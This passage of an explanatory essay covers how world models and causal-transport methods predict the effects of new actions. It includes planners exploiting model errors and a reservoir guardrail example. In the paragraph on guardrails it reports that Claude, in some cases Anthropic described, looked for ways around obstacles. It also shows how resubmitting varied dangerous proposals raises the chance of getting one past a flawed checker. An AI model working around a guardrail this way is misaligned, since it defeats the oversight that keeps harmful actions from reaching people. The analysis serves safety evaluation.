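The team also trained networks in a simulated world with two-dimensional states and actions, which the networks saw only through distorted observations. They used four kinds of distortion and six levels of exploration noise, from σ = 0 to σ = 1, and trained five networks for each combination on 100,000 transitions. They tested all the networks on actions drawn from the same, much broader distribution. Networks trained without exploration noise predicted the effects of recorded behaviour accurately and those of other actions badly. Errors on the other actions shrank as the noise increased. Because the test distribution was the same at every noise level, the experiment supports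 the trend but not the exact factor of 1/σ².

The errors also affected decisions. A planner used each network to choose among 210 six-step action sequences, aiming for goals that at least one of them could reach. When the training data contained little exploration noise, the chosen sequence could end far from where the network had predicted. The planner's error nearly disappeared when the data contained a lot of noise.

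A model can recover the true state of the world without knowing how actions change it. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that a training method called LeJEPA can recover hidden states, up to a rotation, from pairs of successive observations. The proof requires that the states follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and change in a particular way. The training involves no actions, and the paper's theorem about planning takes the correct effects of each action as given and shows that rotating the states does no harm. Zhang and colleagues built on this work, and in their experiments the networks recovered the states well even at σ = 0, where they predicted the effects of new actions poorly.

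Their theory covers only the average next state in linear, Gaussian worlds where each observation reveals the full state. A safety check often needs the probability of a rare disaster, which an average can hide. Assuming linearity also makes the effects of novel actions seem easier to learn than they are. In a linear world with unlimited data, even tiny exploration noise is enough to determine the average effect of every action, provided the noise covers every direction. But an embankment that holds at every recorded rate of outflow and fails at a higher one doesn't respond linearly, and small variations around normal operation would never reveal the danger.

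### Planners and the model's mistakes

A planner compares many candidate actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick actions that the model overrates. Errors about a few unfamiliar actions can therefore be harmful, even if an agent would otherwise rarely take them.

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 equally good plans. The model's estimates of their value contain independent random errors that average zero. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the 990 plans that resemble the training data and 1 for the ten unfamiliar plans. The planner will choose one of the ten unfamiliar plans about 99% of the time, and the model's estimate for the chosen plan will be too high by about 1.5 on average. A developer who tested the model on randomly selected plans would find no bias.

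This sometimes happens in practice. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) examines why planners fail when they use world models that predict visual features. The planner it studies, the cross-entropy method, tries random action sequences, keeps those with the best predicted results, tries variations on them and repeats. When it fails, either it never tried a good sequence or the model ranked a bad one above a good one. To find out which, the paper compares the model's score for a known solution with its scores for the planner's candidates.

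In Metaworld, a set of simulated robot tasks, the model never gave the known solution a better score than the planner's candidates, so searching for longer could not have helped. Two models trained on data from real robots had the same problem in a simulated kitchen. Elsewhere the models scored actions well enough, and the failures came from the search. *Search or Scoring?* explains these results by arguing that world models are accurate near their training data and less accurate further away. More searching helps while the errors are small, but once they are large, it gives the planner more chances to find an action that the model overrates.

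*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares such plans to adversarial images, which are altered to make a classifier mislabel them. With the standard planner, more planning made the model more confident but the plan worse. In seven of the thirteen tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. Previous work had described the cross-entropy method as fairly robust to model errors, but these results make that hard to maintain as a general claim.

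One remedy is to keep the planner's candidate actions close to those in the data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) gives a bound for a model that plans with "skills", compressed representations of short action sequences. The model's error on the planner's first candidates is at most its error on the skills it was trained on, plus a penalty that grows with the difference between the candidates and the training skills. If the planner draws its candidates from the same distribution as the data, the penalty is zero. The bound covers a single prediction step and does not apply directly once the planner starts refining its candidates.

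*Back on Track* (2026) takes a similar approach with robots that get stuck. Its planner looks for corrections near the action the robot would normally take, which reduces the exploitation of model errors but doesn't eliminate it. However, the closer a planner stays to recorded behaviour, the fewer novel actions it can propose, including good ones.

A guardrail has an advantage over a planner if the agent proposes actions without regard to the world model's predictions. It can lose that advantage if the agent can revise a rejected proposal and try again. Suppose the world model wrongly approves 5% of dangerous proposals. If an agent submits twenty different dangerous proposals, and the model's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%. If the proposals are slight variations on one idea, the errors would be correlated and the chance lower. But an agent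 that looks for a way around each obstacle, as Claude did in some of the cases that Anthropic reported, may try quite different ideas, and one may pass because the model is wrong about it.

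## Carrying known effects into a new setting

An action that is new in one place may be familiar in another. The operators of the reservoir above the town never lowered its water very far before a storm, but the operators of a different reservoir may have. Whether their experience is useful here depends on how the two reservoirs differ.

Researchers have long called this problem external validity, and have mostly listed what can go wrong when a result is applied in a new setting. Pearl and Bareinboim instead asked which assumptions would justify applying it there. They call an effect transportable if those assumptions, together with the available data, determine the effect in the new setting.

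The source is the setting where somebody ran an experiment, and the target is the setting where investigators want to know the effect but can only observe. They can be different cities, the same city at different dates, or a pilot project and full-scale operation. An asterisk marks probabilities in the target, so the effect the investigators want to know is P\*(y | do(x)).

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, point out that predicting the effect of an imposed action from records is already a kind of generalisation. The population stays the same, and only the way people come to receive the action changes. In a new setting, other mechanisms may change too.

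### Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that gives the effect of a treatment for each age group. Investigators want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, they can keep the age-specific effects and change the weights:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

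where the sum runs over age groups z. This is called a transport formula. Suppose the treatment cures 80% of young people and 40% of old people. Half the people in Los Angeles are young, so treating everyone there would cure 60%. If only a quarter of New Yorkers are young, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 50%.

Demographers have reweighted figures like this for over a century, but reweighting only works with certain variables. Suppose the trial recorded people's language skills instead of their age. Language skills don't affect who takes the treatment or who recovers, but they tend to improve with age. In Los Angeles, 80% of old people and 20% of young people have strong language skills. The treatment would therefore cure 48% of people with strong skills and 72% of the rest.

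In New York, 65% of people have strong skills. Reweighting by skills gives 0.65 × 0.48 + 0.35 × 0.72, or 56.4%. This is wrong under both of the following explanations for the 65%:

| Why more New Yorkers have strong skills | Share of people who are young | Share of the young with strong skills | Cured if everyone is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Yorkers are older | 25% | 20% | 50% |
| New Yorkers acquire skills earlier | 50% | 50% | 60% |

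If New Yorkers differ from people in Los Angeles only in acquiring skills earlier, the overall figure from Los Angeles applies unchanged. If New Yorkers are older, the investigators need to reweight the Los Angeles results by age, which nobody recorded. New York would have the same share of people with strong skills under either explanation. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that whether and how an effect carries over to a new setting depends on the causal relations between the variables as well as on their statistics.

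Their remaining example concerns a variable that the treatment itself affects. A trial finds that a drug prevents heart disease, partly by lowering cholesterol. Manufacturers then start selling other products that lower cholesterol, so people on the drug now have different cholesterol levels from those in the trial. If z is the cholesterol level, the correct formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)

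The weights now come from the cholesterol levels of people in the target who take the drug. Suppose 10% of people on the drug develop heart disease if their cholesterol is low and 20% if it is high. In the trial, half of those on the drug had low cholesterol, so 15% developed heart disease. If 80% of those on the drug in the target have low cholesterol, the figure falls to 12%. If 60% of the target's whole population has low cholesterol, weighting by the population's levels, as one would with age, gives 14% instead.

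This formula fails if an unrecorded factor influences both who takes the drug and how high their cholesterol is. For instance, health-conscious people might be more likely to take the drug and also eat better. The cholesterol levels of people who chose the drug then don't show what it would do for everyone, and no other formula can recover the effect from the same data. The investigators would need a second trial in the target. They could run it cheaply, since they would only have to measure cholesterol, not wait for heart disease to develop.

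### Marking the differences on a diagram

Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions with selection diagrams, which are ordinary causal diagrams with extra markers called selection nodes. A marker S points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the source and the target, either because the equation differs or because the unrecorded factors in it have a different distribution. In the first example S points to age, and in the last it points to cholesterol.

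Investigators make an assumption whenever they leave a marker out. If no marker points to the outcome, they are assuming that the outcome arises from its causes in the same way in both settings. If they know of no shared mechanism, they need a marker pointing to every variable. The source experiment then can't help them, and they have to work out the effect from the target's own records.

A marker on the action itself doesn't prevent transport, because do(x) overrides whatever would have determined the action. The trial result still transports even if New Yorkers choose treatments for entirely different reasons from people in Los Angeles. Likewise, a world model can use an effect from a site with a different behaviour policy, as long as that effect came from an experiment or a valid adjustment.

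Once the diagram is complete, the problem becomes one of algebra. Moving from the source to the target amounts to conditioning on S, so the effect in New York is P(y | do(x), s). The investigators apply the three rules of the do-calculus until no term contains both a do and an s. They can then estimate every term with a do from the source experiment and every term with an s from observations in the target. For the age example, they begin by splitting the effect by age:

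P(y | do(x), s) = Σ P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s)

Among people of the same age who receive the same treatment, the city makes no difference to the outcome, so Rule 1 removes s from the first factor. The treatment doesn't change anyone's age, so Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second. The result is the reweighting formula.

The same method handles longer chains. Suppose a treatment x affects w, which affects z, which affects the outcome, and only the step from w to z differs between the settings. One of Pearl and Bareinboim's formulas covers a diagram of this kind:

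P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) Σ P(w | do(x)) P\*(z | w)

where the first sum runs over z and the second over w. The experiment supplies the first and second factors, and observations in the target supply the third. Nobody has to repeat the experiment in the target, or even measure w, z and the outcome together in the source.

### What the completeness results establish

Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) give an algorithm that takes a selection diagram and returns a transport formula whenever one exists. Otherwise, the algorithm finds an s-hedge, a pattern in the diagram that proves no such formula exists. They also prove that the do-calculus is complete for finding transport formulas, as it is for answering causal questions from observations alone.

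The simplest s-hedge has an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome, together with a marker on the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl use an example to prove that this structure prevents transport. In a medical version of their example, each person takes a treatment only if a hidden coin toss lands heads. In the source, people recover only if they have heads and go untreated or have tails and are treated, so nobody in the observational records recovers. When experimenters impose the treatment on everyone, the half with tails recover.

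In the target, everyone on record recovers. Perhaps the rule is reversed there, and people recover if their treatment and coin match, or perhaps everyone there recovers regardless of what they take. Both possibilities agree with all the records from both places and with every experiment in the source. But if everyone in the target had to take the treatment, half would recover in the first case and all of them in the second.

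Completeness again depends on the diagram being correct. Pearl and Bareinboim admit that knowing where two populations differ is more demanding than drawing a causal diagram for one. The results also describe a worst case, in which any variable may change the effect of any other. With a further defensible assumption, such as that a treatment never makes anyone worse, an investigator may be able to transport effects that the algorithm rejects.

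### A second reservoir

Suppose another reservoir stands above another town. For some years, repairs forced its operators to keep the water low at times that had nothing to do with storms. Its logs include the weather. When the water was low, floods followed in 5% of storms and never in calm weather. Since the repairs were unrelated to the weather or to anything else that causes floods, they worked like an experiment. Storms occur there 10% of the time, so

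P(flood | do(low water)) = 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.5%

At the first reservoir, storms occur 20% of the time. The transport formula keeps the flood rates for each kind of weather and changes the weights:

P\*(flood | do(low water)) = 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0 = 1%

For comparison, the flood risk at the first reservoir is 11.6% if the agent opens the gates in the ordinary way. The only fact about the first reservoir that the calculation requires is how often storms occur there. The reservoir's logs don't include the weather, but a weather service could supply the figure, because nobody has to match storms with gate settings.

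The calculation assumes that floods depend on storms and water level in the same way in both places. The selection diagram therefore has no marker pointing to floods, only markers pointing to the weather and to the water level, which the two sets of operators controlled for different reasons. The assumption could easily be false, because the second town may stand on higher ground or its river may have a wider channel. "Storm" may also mean something milder there, just as the same language skills went with different ages in different cities. If the engineers have to add a marker pointing to floods, they can no longer use the 5%, and the first reservoir has no low-water records to replace it.

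Transport also carries over any sampling error. If the 5% comes from one flood in twenty storms, the true rate could be as high as 22% at the 95% confidence level. Storms would then contribute a flood risk of 4.3% at the first reservoir.

A shift in an unrecorded factor can even reverse which action is better. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (Park and Lee, 2025) gives the example of doctors who want to use data on heart patients in Houston to treat patients in Boston, where unrecorded factors such as diet and exercise may differ. Suppose that in both cities, patients with a certain diet do well only without a drug, and all other patients do well only with it. If 40% of Houston's patients have this diet, giving everyone the drug helps 60% of them and withholding it helps 40%. If 70% of Boston's patients have it, giving everyone the drug helps only 30%, and withholding it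 becomes the better policy because it helps 70%.

### Intervals when there is no formula

If the data and the diagram don't determine an effect exactly, they may still limit it to a range. This is called partial transportability. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) defines the task as using data from related settings, and assumptions about those settings, to bound a quantity in the target setting.

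Suppose all the repairs at the second reservoir had been done in calm weather. The logs would record no floods in calm weather with low water, but they would contain no data on storms. The flood rate in storms could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the risk at the first reservoir would be between 0% and 20%. If all the repairs had been done during storms, the calm-weather rate would be unknown, and the risk would be between 1% and 81%. Both ranges extend above and below a guardrail threshold of 15%, so neither would determine whether to grant approval. If the engineers could also assume that floods are no more likely in calm weather than in storms, the second range would shrink to between 1% and 5%, which is low enough for approval.

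Data from a third reservoir might also fill the gap. Pearl showed that investigators can combine several studies, even if no single study would be enough, when they can break the effect into parts and transport each part from at least one of the studies. He contrasts this with conventional meta-analysis, which he criticizes for taking weighted averages of studies from different populations to draw conclusions about yet another population.

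In their 2026 paper, Park and Lee use this approach to help an agent choose between actions. They break each action's reward into causal factors, take the factors they can from the sources and bound the others. The resulting interval for the reward holds for every model of the target that fits the data and the diagram. The agent can then ignore any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound, so it needs fewer trials to find a good one. Their guarantee on the agent's performance holds only if the bounds are valid, so a missing marker in the diagram could lead the agent to rule out the best action.

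Bounds of this kind also apply to predictions. In an example from *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, a classifier that uses the direct causes of an outcome has a loss of 20% in every setting. A classifier that uses only a consequence of the outcome has a small loss in every setting, because the mechanism that produces the consequence is the same everywhere. So a predictor can transfer well without relying on causes. However, a guardrail can't use the consequences of a flood to predict it, because the guardrail has to allow or block an action before the flood happens.

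### One map for every question

The do-calculus deals with one effect at a time, and it gives no number if an effect isn't transportable or if nobody has collected data in the target setting. In *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026) try to address both limitations by relating the whole source model to the whole target model.

Felekis and colleagues borrow from the theory of causal abstraction, which studies when one causal model is a faithful, usually coarser, version of another. In a transport problem, both models have the same variables and diagram. They look for a single map that turns the source's distribution of outcomes under each intervention into the target's. The map may change only the variables whose mechanisms differ. If such a map exists, every effect in the target follows from it. But it may not exist even if each effect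 has its own transport formula.

When no exact map exists or can be found, their method looks for a good approximate one. The user states how far the mechanisms and unrecorded factors in the target might differ from those in the source. The method then chooses the map with the smallest worst-case error within those limits. It turns the remaining error into an interval around the predicted effect, and the interval contains the true effect for every target within the limits.

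The limits are the weak point, as two of the experiments show. The first was a simulation of the simplest s-hedge, with a hidden common cause and a changed outcome mechanism. Felekis and colleagues chose the limits that made the mapped source look most like observations of the target. When they also gave the method the direction and size of the mechanism's shift, its intervals contained both of the effects they tested. Without that information, the narrower of the method's two kinds of interval missed one effect, ending at 1.72 when the true value was 1.80.

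The second experiment used real data on whether tree cover along urban streams in Portland affects the oxygen in the water. The source was 247 samples from several watersheds, and the target was Fanno Creek, with 100 samples. Nobody had changed the creek's tree cover to measure the effect, so the values treated as correct came from a causal model of the creek. The tightest non-zero limits matched observations of the creek best, but with those limits the narrower intervals missed the correct value at all four levels of tree cover. They contained it only once the limits were about ten times as wide, which made the match with the observations worse.

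Anyone who chose the limits by observational validation would therefore have been confidently wrong about the creek. The limits have to be based on knowledge of how much the two places differ. The method also requires a known causal diagram and linear mechanisms.

### Actions that are new everywhere

Standard transport carries over an effect that someone has already measured in another setting. Pearl and Bareinboim's definition takes the results of the source experiments as given, and the formula for the reservoir requires the flood rate after a rapid drain in each kind of weather. If neither reservoir has ever had a rapid drain, there is no such rate to reweight. The earlier models, which put the flood risk from a rapid drain at 1% and 90%, could both also fit the second reservoir's logs. The completeness results don't help, because they concern effects that the source experiments have already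 established.

The engineers can still learn from the second reservoir how storms and water level produce floods. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that if no marker points to a variable, the joint effect of all its direct causes on it is transportable. This holds however those causes got their values, so the engineers can carry over the flood rates for low water whether repairs, open gates or something else lowered it. The resulting 1% is the flood risk when the water is low. It is also the flood risk after a rapid drain only if the drain reliably lowers the water and affects flooding in no other way.

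Even a shared mechanism is known only under the conditions where someone has observed it. Felekis and colleagues note that an intervention can push a variable's causes to values that never occur in the observational data, and they require the source and target mechanisms to match at those values too. If the repairs never took the second reservoir below half full, its logs contain no flood rates from when it was nearly empty.

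A new action that looks like another version of an old one may have a different effect. Bareinboim and Pearl discuss treatments such as "exercise at least 15 minutes a day", which people can carry out in many ways, and they treat predicting the effect of one version from a study of another as a transport problem. A rapid drain would keep the water low, as the repair crews did, but the crews may have lowered it over several weeks, and the agent proposes to do it in hours.

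## Predicting a new action from the mechanisms it acts through

Nobody has drained either reservoir rapidly, so the engineers have no measured effect to carry over. In *Econometric Causality*, James Heckman (2023) separates applying known effects in new settings from forecasting the effects of interventions that nobody has experienced. Economists have worked on the second problem since the 1940s, because governments keep proposing new kinds of taxes and programmes. Their main method is to find something familiar that the new action would change, and work out the effect from that change.

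### The composition formula

Suppose an action a affects an outcome Y only by changing an intermediate variable Z. Then

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(z | do(a)) P(y | do(z))

where the sum runs over the values of Z. This is the composition formula. It combines the action's effect on Z with Z's effect on the outcome, so nobody needs to have observed the action and the outcome together.

*Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (Heckman, 1999) explains how Jacob Marschak used this idea in 1953 to predict the effect of a tax that no government had tried. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose buyers demand 100 − 10p units of a good when they pay a price p, and sellers supply 10p units when they receive p. Without a tax, the price settles at 5 and people trade 50 units. Under a 50% tax, buyers pay 1.5p when sellers receive p, so 100 − 15p = 10p. Sellers then receive 4, buyers pay 6, and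 trade falls to 40 units. Buyers have never faced this tax, but they have faced high prices, and Marschak assumed that they respond to a price the same way whether a tax or a bad harvest raised it.

Heckman stresses that the forecast requires linking the tax to a kind of variation that has already occurred, as well as knowing how people respond to prices. If a government introduced random taxes into an economy that had never had comparable uncertainty, no past data would show how people respond. The past variation must also have been wide enough. If buyers had never paid more than 5.50, the forecast would depend on a guess about demand at 6. Marschak avoided this difficulty by assuming that demand and supply are straight lines.

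For the rapid drain, Z is the water level. If a rapid drain always makes the water low, the formula gives the 1% risk already calculated from the second reservoir's logs, and a guardrail with a threshold of 15% would approve the drain.

This answer depends on several assumptions:

- The engineers know what the action does to Z, although nobody has taken it.
- Z has already taken the resulting values, for other reasons.
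- The effect of those values on the outcome is identifiable, from an experiment or a valid adjustment.
- Z affects the outcome by the same mechanism when the new action sets it. Economists call this property autonomy, and philosophers call it modularity.
- The action affects the outcome only through Z. This is the exclusion restriction.

If the action's effect on Z varies, the formula requires that whatever causes the variation doesn't also affect the outcome. Suppose the drain always lowers the water in calm weather but succeeds in only 75% of storms, because the river refills the reservoir. Suppose also that high water carries the same flood risks as closed gates. The drain works 95% of the time overall, so the formula gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 2%. This is too low because all the failures happen in storms, when high water is most dangerous. Calm periods add no risk, so calculating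 the risk separately for each kind of weather gives 0.20 × (0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 80%), or 4.75%.

World models that predict one step at a time apply the same formula, with the next state in place of Z. Kori and Russo therefore require that the variables driving both the predictions and the agent's goals appear in the model's observations or in the state it infers from them. If a model's state includes the water level but not the condition of the embankment, its developers have assumed, perhaps without noticing, that a rapid drain can't damage the embankment.

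### When the action has another path

While a reservoir is full, water soaks into the embankment, and the pressure of the water against its inner face helps hold the slope in place. The soil has time to drain if the level falls over several weeks, but if it falls within hours, that support disappears while the soil is still full of water, and the slope can slide. In the reservoir where this happens, the flood risk from a rapid drain is 90%, although the composition formula gives 1%. The 1% is still correct when the water level fell slowly. The exclusion restriction fails because the speed of the drain affects the embankment directly.

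One could repair the formula by including the speed in Z, so that Z becomes "low water, reached within hours". This makes the exclusion restriction more plausible, but Z has never taken this value at either reservoir. The same trade-off arises with any new action. Describing the situation after the action more fully leaves fewer paths outside Z, but makes it less likely that Z has taken the same value before. If Z described everything, the exclusion restriction would be trivially true, but the formula would be useless because no past situation would match Z.

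Engineers can make a better prediction if they know which physical quantity lies on the other path, in this case the pressure of the water trapped in the soil. If heavy rain has produced similar pressures in other embankments, records of how those embankments behaved could help predict the effect of a rapid drain.

A careful account of one path from an action to an outcome can miss other paths. Cartwright (2021), in *Rigour versus the need for evidential diversity*, recalls the philosopher Germund Hesslow's example of birth-control pills. The pills can cause thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. The two effects could cancel out, so someone who traced only one path would predict a change that never appears in the overall figures. Cartwright adds that an account of one path from one cause omits the other causes that may affect the outcome.

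Sometimes the data contain what is needed to predict a new action's effects, because the new action is an old one with a part removed. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) divide a treatment into components that could in principle be given separately. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) discusses a health programme that teaches patients to manage their own symptoms and also provides care management, which helps them use health services effectively. The organisers expect cuts and want to know what would happen if they dropped the care management.

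Suppose 70% of patients on the full programme use services effectively, compared with 30% under usual care. On the programme, 60% of patients who use services effectively have a good quality of life, as do 40% of the others. The overall share with a good quality of life on the full programme is 0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 40%, or 54%. The prediction for the reduced version keeps the 60% and 40% but uses the rate of effective service use from usual care, which gives 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 40%, or 46%.

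This assumes that patients on the reduced programme would use services just as they do under usual care. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* describes the estimate as conservative, because patients who manage their symptoms better may also use services better. The data from the full programme must also cover the whole range of service use found under usual care.

### Autonomy

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explains autonomy with a car. On a flat, dry road, someone could measure exactly how the car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. The relation would be good enough for driving the car, but any change in the engine could make it wrong. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more autonomy, because they describe how some parts of the car work whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo took the term from the economist Ragnar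 Frisch and made it a matter of degree, so a relation is more autonomous if it would still hold under more of the possible changes in the rest of the system.

His example from banking resembles the reservoir operators' logs. Suppose banks raise interest rates whenever their lending exceeds people's savings. Excess lending also pushes prices up, so the records show prices and interest rates rising together. But in Haavelmo's model, keeping interest rates high would reduce lending and lower prices. The recorded relation holds only as long as the banks follow their rule, so we can't use it to predict the effect of a different rule. Tjalling Koopmans, quoted on the economics blog Uneasy Money, used the phrase "an instrument of unknown reliability" for a regularity that nobody has traced to its underlying causes.

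According to Haavelmo, no formal test can establish which relations are autonomous, since two equations can have the same form and fit the same data but differ in which changes they would continue to hold under. He calls finding autonomous relations an art that depends on factual knowledge.

Haavelmo also explains why a careful modeller can leave out a factor that matters. He distinguishes a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a particular dataset it accounts for. Water trapped in the embankment has a large potential influence on floods but no factual influence in the operators' logs, because the level never fell quickly. A developer who removed every variable that didn't improve predictions on those logs would remove this one. Haavelmo thought economists often made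 this mistake. The relations in their data looked simpler than theory suggested, so they discarded the parts of the theory that would have explained a later break in those relations.

Economists came to call relations "structural" if they stay the same under a class of policies. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, draws from Marschak the practical lesson that many questions require only a few stable quantities, not a complete model of the economy. To approve a slow drain, a guardrail would need an estimate of how low water affects floods, but not an explanation of why storms occur.

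In practice, structural estimates have often been fragile. Heckman lists cases in which small changes in the assumptions produced absurd results. In 1986, Robert LaLonde compared standard methods with a job-training experiment, and many economists concluded that the methods couldn't reproduce the experiment's findings. Heckman and a colleague later found that models that had passed tests on data from before the programme came close to the experimental result. This supports the approach, but only for models that have passed such tests.

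### Can one mechanism change alone?

Pearl and Bareinboim build autonomy into the do-operator, which changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone. Nancy Cartwright has long argued that real systems often don't work like this. One of her examples is a carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber affects several relations between air, fuel and engine power. Reshaping the chamber to alter one of these relations will alter the others too.

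The philosopher James Woodward, who defended modularity with Daniel Hausman, replied that two equations that can't be changed separately don't represent separate mechanisms. The modeller should then look for a better set of equations, perhaps one that includes the shape of the chamber.

Woodward's reply is a reasonable standard for a correct causal model, but it doesn't help the engineers find out whether their model meets it. If the agent drains the reservoir by cutting a channel through the embankment, the cut lowers the water level and also changes how the embankment responds to the next storm. A model that treats the cut only as a change in the water level won't predict the second effect, even if all its equations were accurate before the cut.

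### The Lucas critique

A change in policy can change how people behave. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, the economist Robert Lucas (1976) argued that this made the large economic models of the time unsuitable for comparing policies. He didn't dispute that they made good short-term forecasts. But their equations summarised people's decisions, which depend on expectations, so a policy that changes expectations also changes the equations. Lucas concluded that a model's success in forecasting was no evidence that it could predict the effects of a new policy.

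One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Suppose a machine costs $100 and loses 15% of its value each year, and the firm's cost of capital is 14%. Owning the machine for a year costs the firm $114 − $85, or $29. A permanent 10% credit lowers the price of new machines, but it also lowers the resale value of old ones, so the yearly cost falls by only $2.90.

Suppose the credit is absent for five years on average and then lasts for one. A firm that buys while it is available pays $90 for a machine whose resale value won't reflect the discount. The cost of a year's use is then $13.10 lower than in years without the credit, because in those years firms pay full price and risk a fall in resale value if the credit returns.

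The temporary credit therefore has about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one, and in an extreme case Lucas's formula gives a ratio of about 7. Earlier estimates of the credit's effect had treated every change as permanent. Lucas used a simplified model in which firms adjust within a year, and he expected a more realistic one to give a somewhat smaller ratio. He added that working out what firms had expected from the American credit of 1962 would be difficult or even impossible, because the policy was new.

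His best-known example concerns inflation. In his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for higher demand for their own goods. Suppose they expect 2% inflation, and output rises by 0.5% for every percentage point above that. A government that saw this stable relation in records from the period might conclude that 6% inflation would raise output by 2%. But the gain would disappear once firms came to expect 6%.

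Lucas thought that economists could predict how people would respond to simple rules that a government announces and people understand, because economists can then work out what people will expect. He thought that no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

Heckman describes the problem as a missing variable, people's expectations. A model that included them correctly would remain stable when the policy changed. He says the evidence that policy changes disrupted the economic models of the period is mixed at best, but that the supply shocks of the 1970s certainly disrupted them. The logic of the critique doesn't depend on that history, but it doesn't establish how large the errors will be in any particular case.

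The same problem arises when an AI agent acts among people who notice what it does. Suppose the reservoir operators opened the gates mainly before storms, and residents learned to clear their cellars when they saw the gates open. Floods that came after the gates opened would then have caused little damage. If the agent opens the gates in all weather, residents will eventually stop clearing their cellars. A world model trained on the old logs would still predict little damage, even if it predicted the floods perfectly.

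The first time the agent opens the gates in calm weather, residents will probably respond as usual, so the model's prediction may be right, but by the twentieth time it may be wrong. A guardrail that evaluates each action separately can therefore approve a series of actions without ever assessing their combined effect. To predict that effect, the model would need to represent residents' expectations and how those expectations change.

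Other software can respond too. A website may start to block an agent that makes too many requests, or a competitor's pricing program may match the agent's discounts. Developers can sometimes test such software directly, but the results may no longer hold after its owner updates it. An attacker who learns which actions the guardrail approves can also adapt, and has a reason to hide the adaptation until it succeeds.

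### Physical law

The flow of water doesn't depend on expectations, and physical laws are about as autonomous as any relations we know. They can supply the new action's effect on Z, the part of the composition formula that no record contains. Suppose the agent wants to drain 10 million cubic metres of water, and the outlets can carry away 200 cubic metres per second more than the river brings in. Because water is conserved, the drain will take about 14 hours. The engineers can rely on this figure even though nobody has tried the drain, provided they have measured the volume and the flows correctly.

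But the calculation leaves out the embankment. The laws of physics also apply there, and an engineer who included soil and water pressure might predict the slide. A model can therefore be consistent with every law it contains and still fail because it omits a process that matters only under the new action. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the constancy of nature in their 2026 proposal, but that constancy doesn't prevent such failures.

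Many engineering formulas are also approximations that hold only in certain conditions. When water flows slowly and smoothly through a narrow pipe, the pressure lost to friction is proportional to the water's speed. When the flow becomes turbulent, the loss grows roughly with the square of the speed. A tenfold increase in speed within the turbulent range multiplies the loss by roughly a hundred, whereas the formula for smooth flow would predict a factor of ten. The underlying laws of motion haven't changed, but the simpler formula no longer follows from them. Haavelmo argued that any relation may depend on a more basic one that would hold under more changes.

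Program code can serve a similar purpose for an agent that works on computers. If the documentation is correct, a command to delete a folder will delete it even if nobody has deleted that folder before. But another program may copy every deletion to the backups, and a world model that includes only the delete command will wrongly predict that the files can be recovered.

### Actions with no single effect

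The composition formula also assumes that do(a) and do(z) each describe a definite intervention. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines showed how this assumption can fail with the example of total cholesterol, which is largely the sum of LDL and HDL. Doctors believed at the time that LDL promotes heart disease and HDL prevents it. In an invented example, each 10 points of LDL add one percentage point to a person's risk, and each 10 points of HDL subtract two. Lowering total cholesterol by 20 points then reduces the risk by two percentage points if only LDL falls, but increases it by four if only HDL falls. The effect of lowering total cholesterol by 20 points therefore has no single value unless we specify how much each kind changes.

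For some causes, it isn't clear what an intervention would be. *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025) discusses how chronic pain affects mortality by leading doctors to prescribe opioids. No policy can set a person's pain to a chosen level, so the paper considers a narrower variable that accounts for pain's effect on prescriptions and that a policy could feasibly change. This makes the question more definite, but the method still fails unless the narrower variable affects mortality only through prescriptions (an exclusion restriction).

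A related difficulty is that one treatment can come in several versions, which Miguel Hernán and Tyler VanderWeele studied in 2011. Data on a loosely described action give an average over the versions people used. Suppose an agent proposes to "free up disk space". In the past, staff did this by deleting temporary files 95% of the time, which never caused harm, and by deleting old projects 5% of the time, which caused harm in 40% of cases. The average risk is 2%, but if the agent intends to delete old projects, the risk is 40%. A guardrail can avoid underestimating the risk by checking the exact command, although that command may well be new.

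## Predicting new combinations and new magnitudes of known actions

An agent may propose to combine actions that people have only taken separately, or to take a familiar action further than anyone has before. The available data then cover the parts of the new action or smaller versions of it. Several theorems give conditions under which those data determine the new action's effect. Each theorem relies mainly on an assumption about how effects combine or how they grow with the size of the action.

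### Combinations with limited interactions

Suppose the reservoir has a spillway, main gates and a set of pumps, each either on or off. The setting (1,1,0) means the spillway and gates are open and the pumps are off. The operators have run experiments with six of the eight possible settings. They have never used the spillway and the pumps together, so they have no data on (1,1,1) or (1,0,1).

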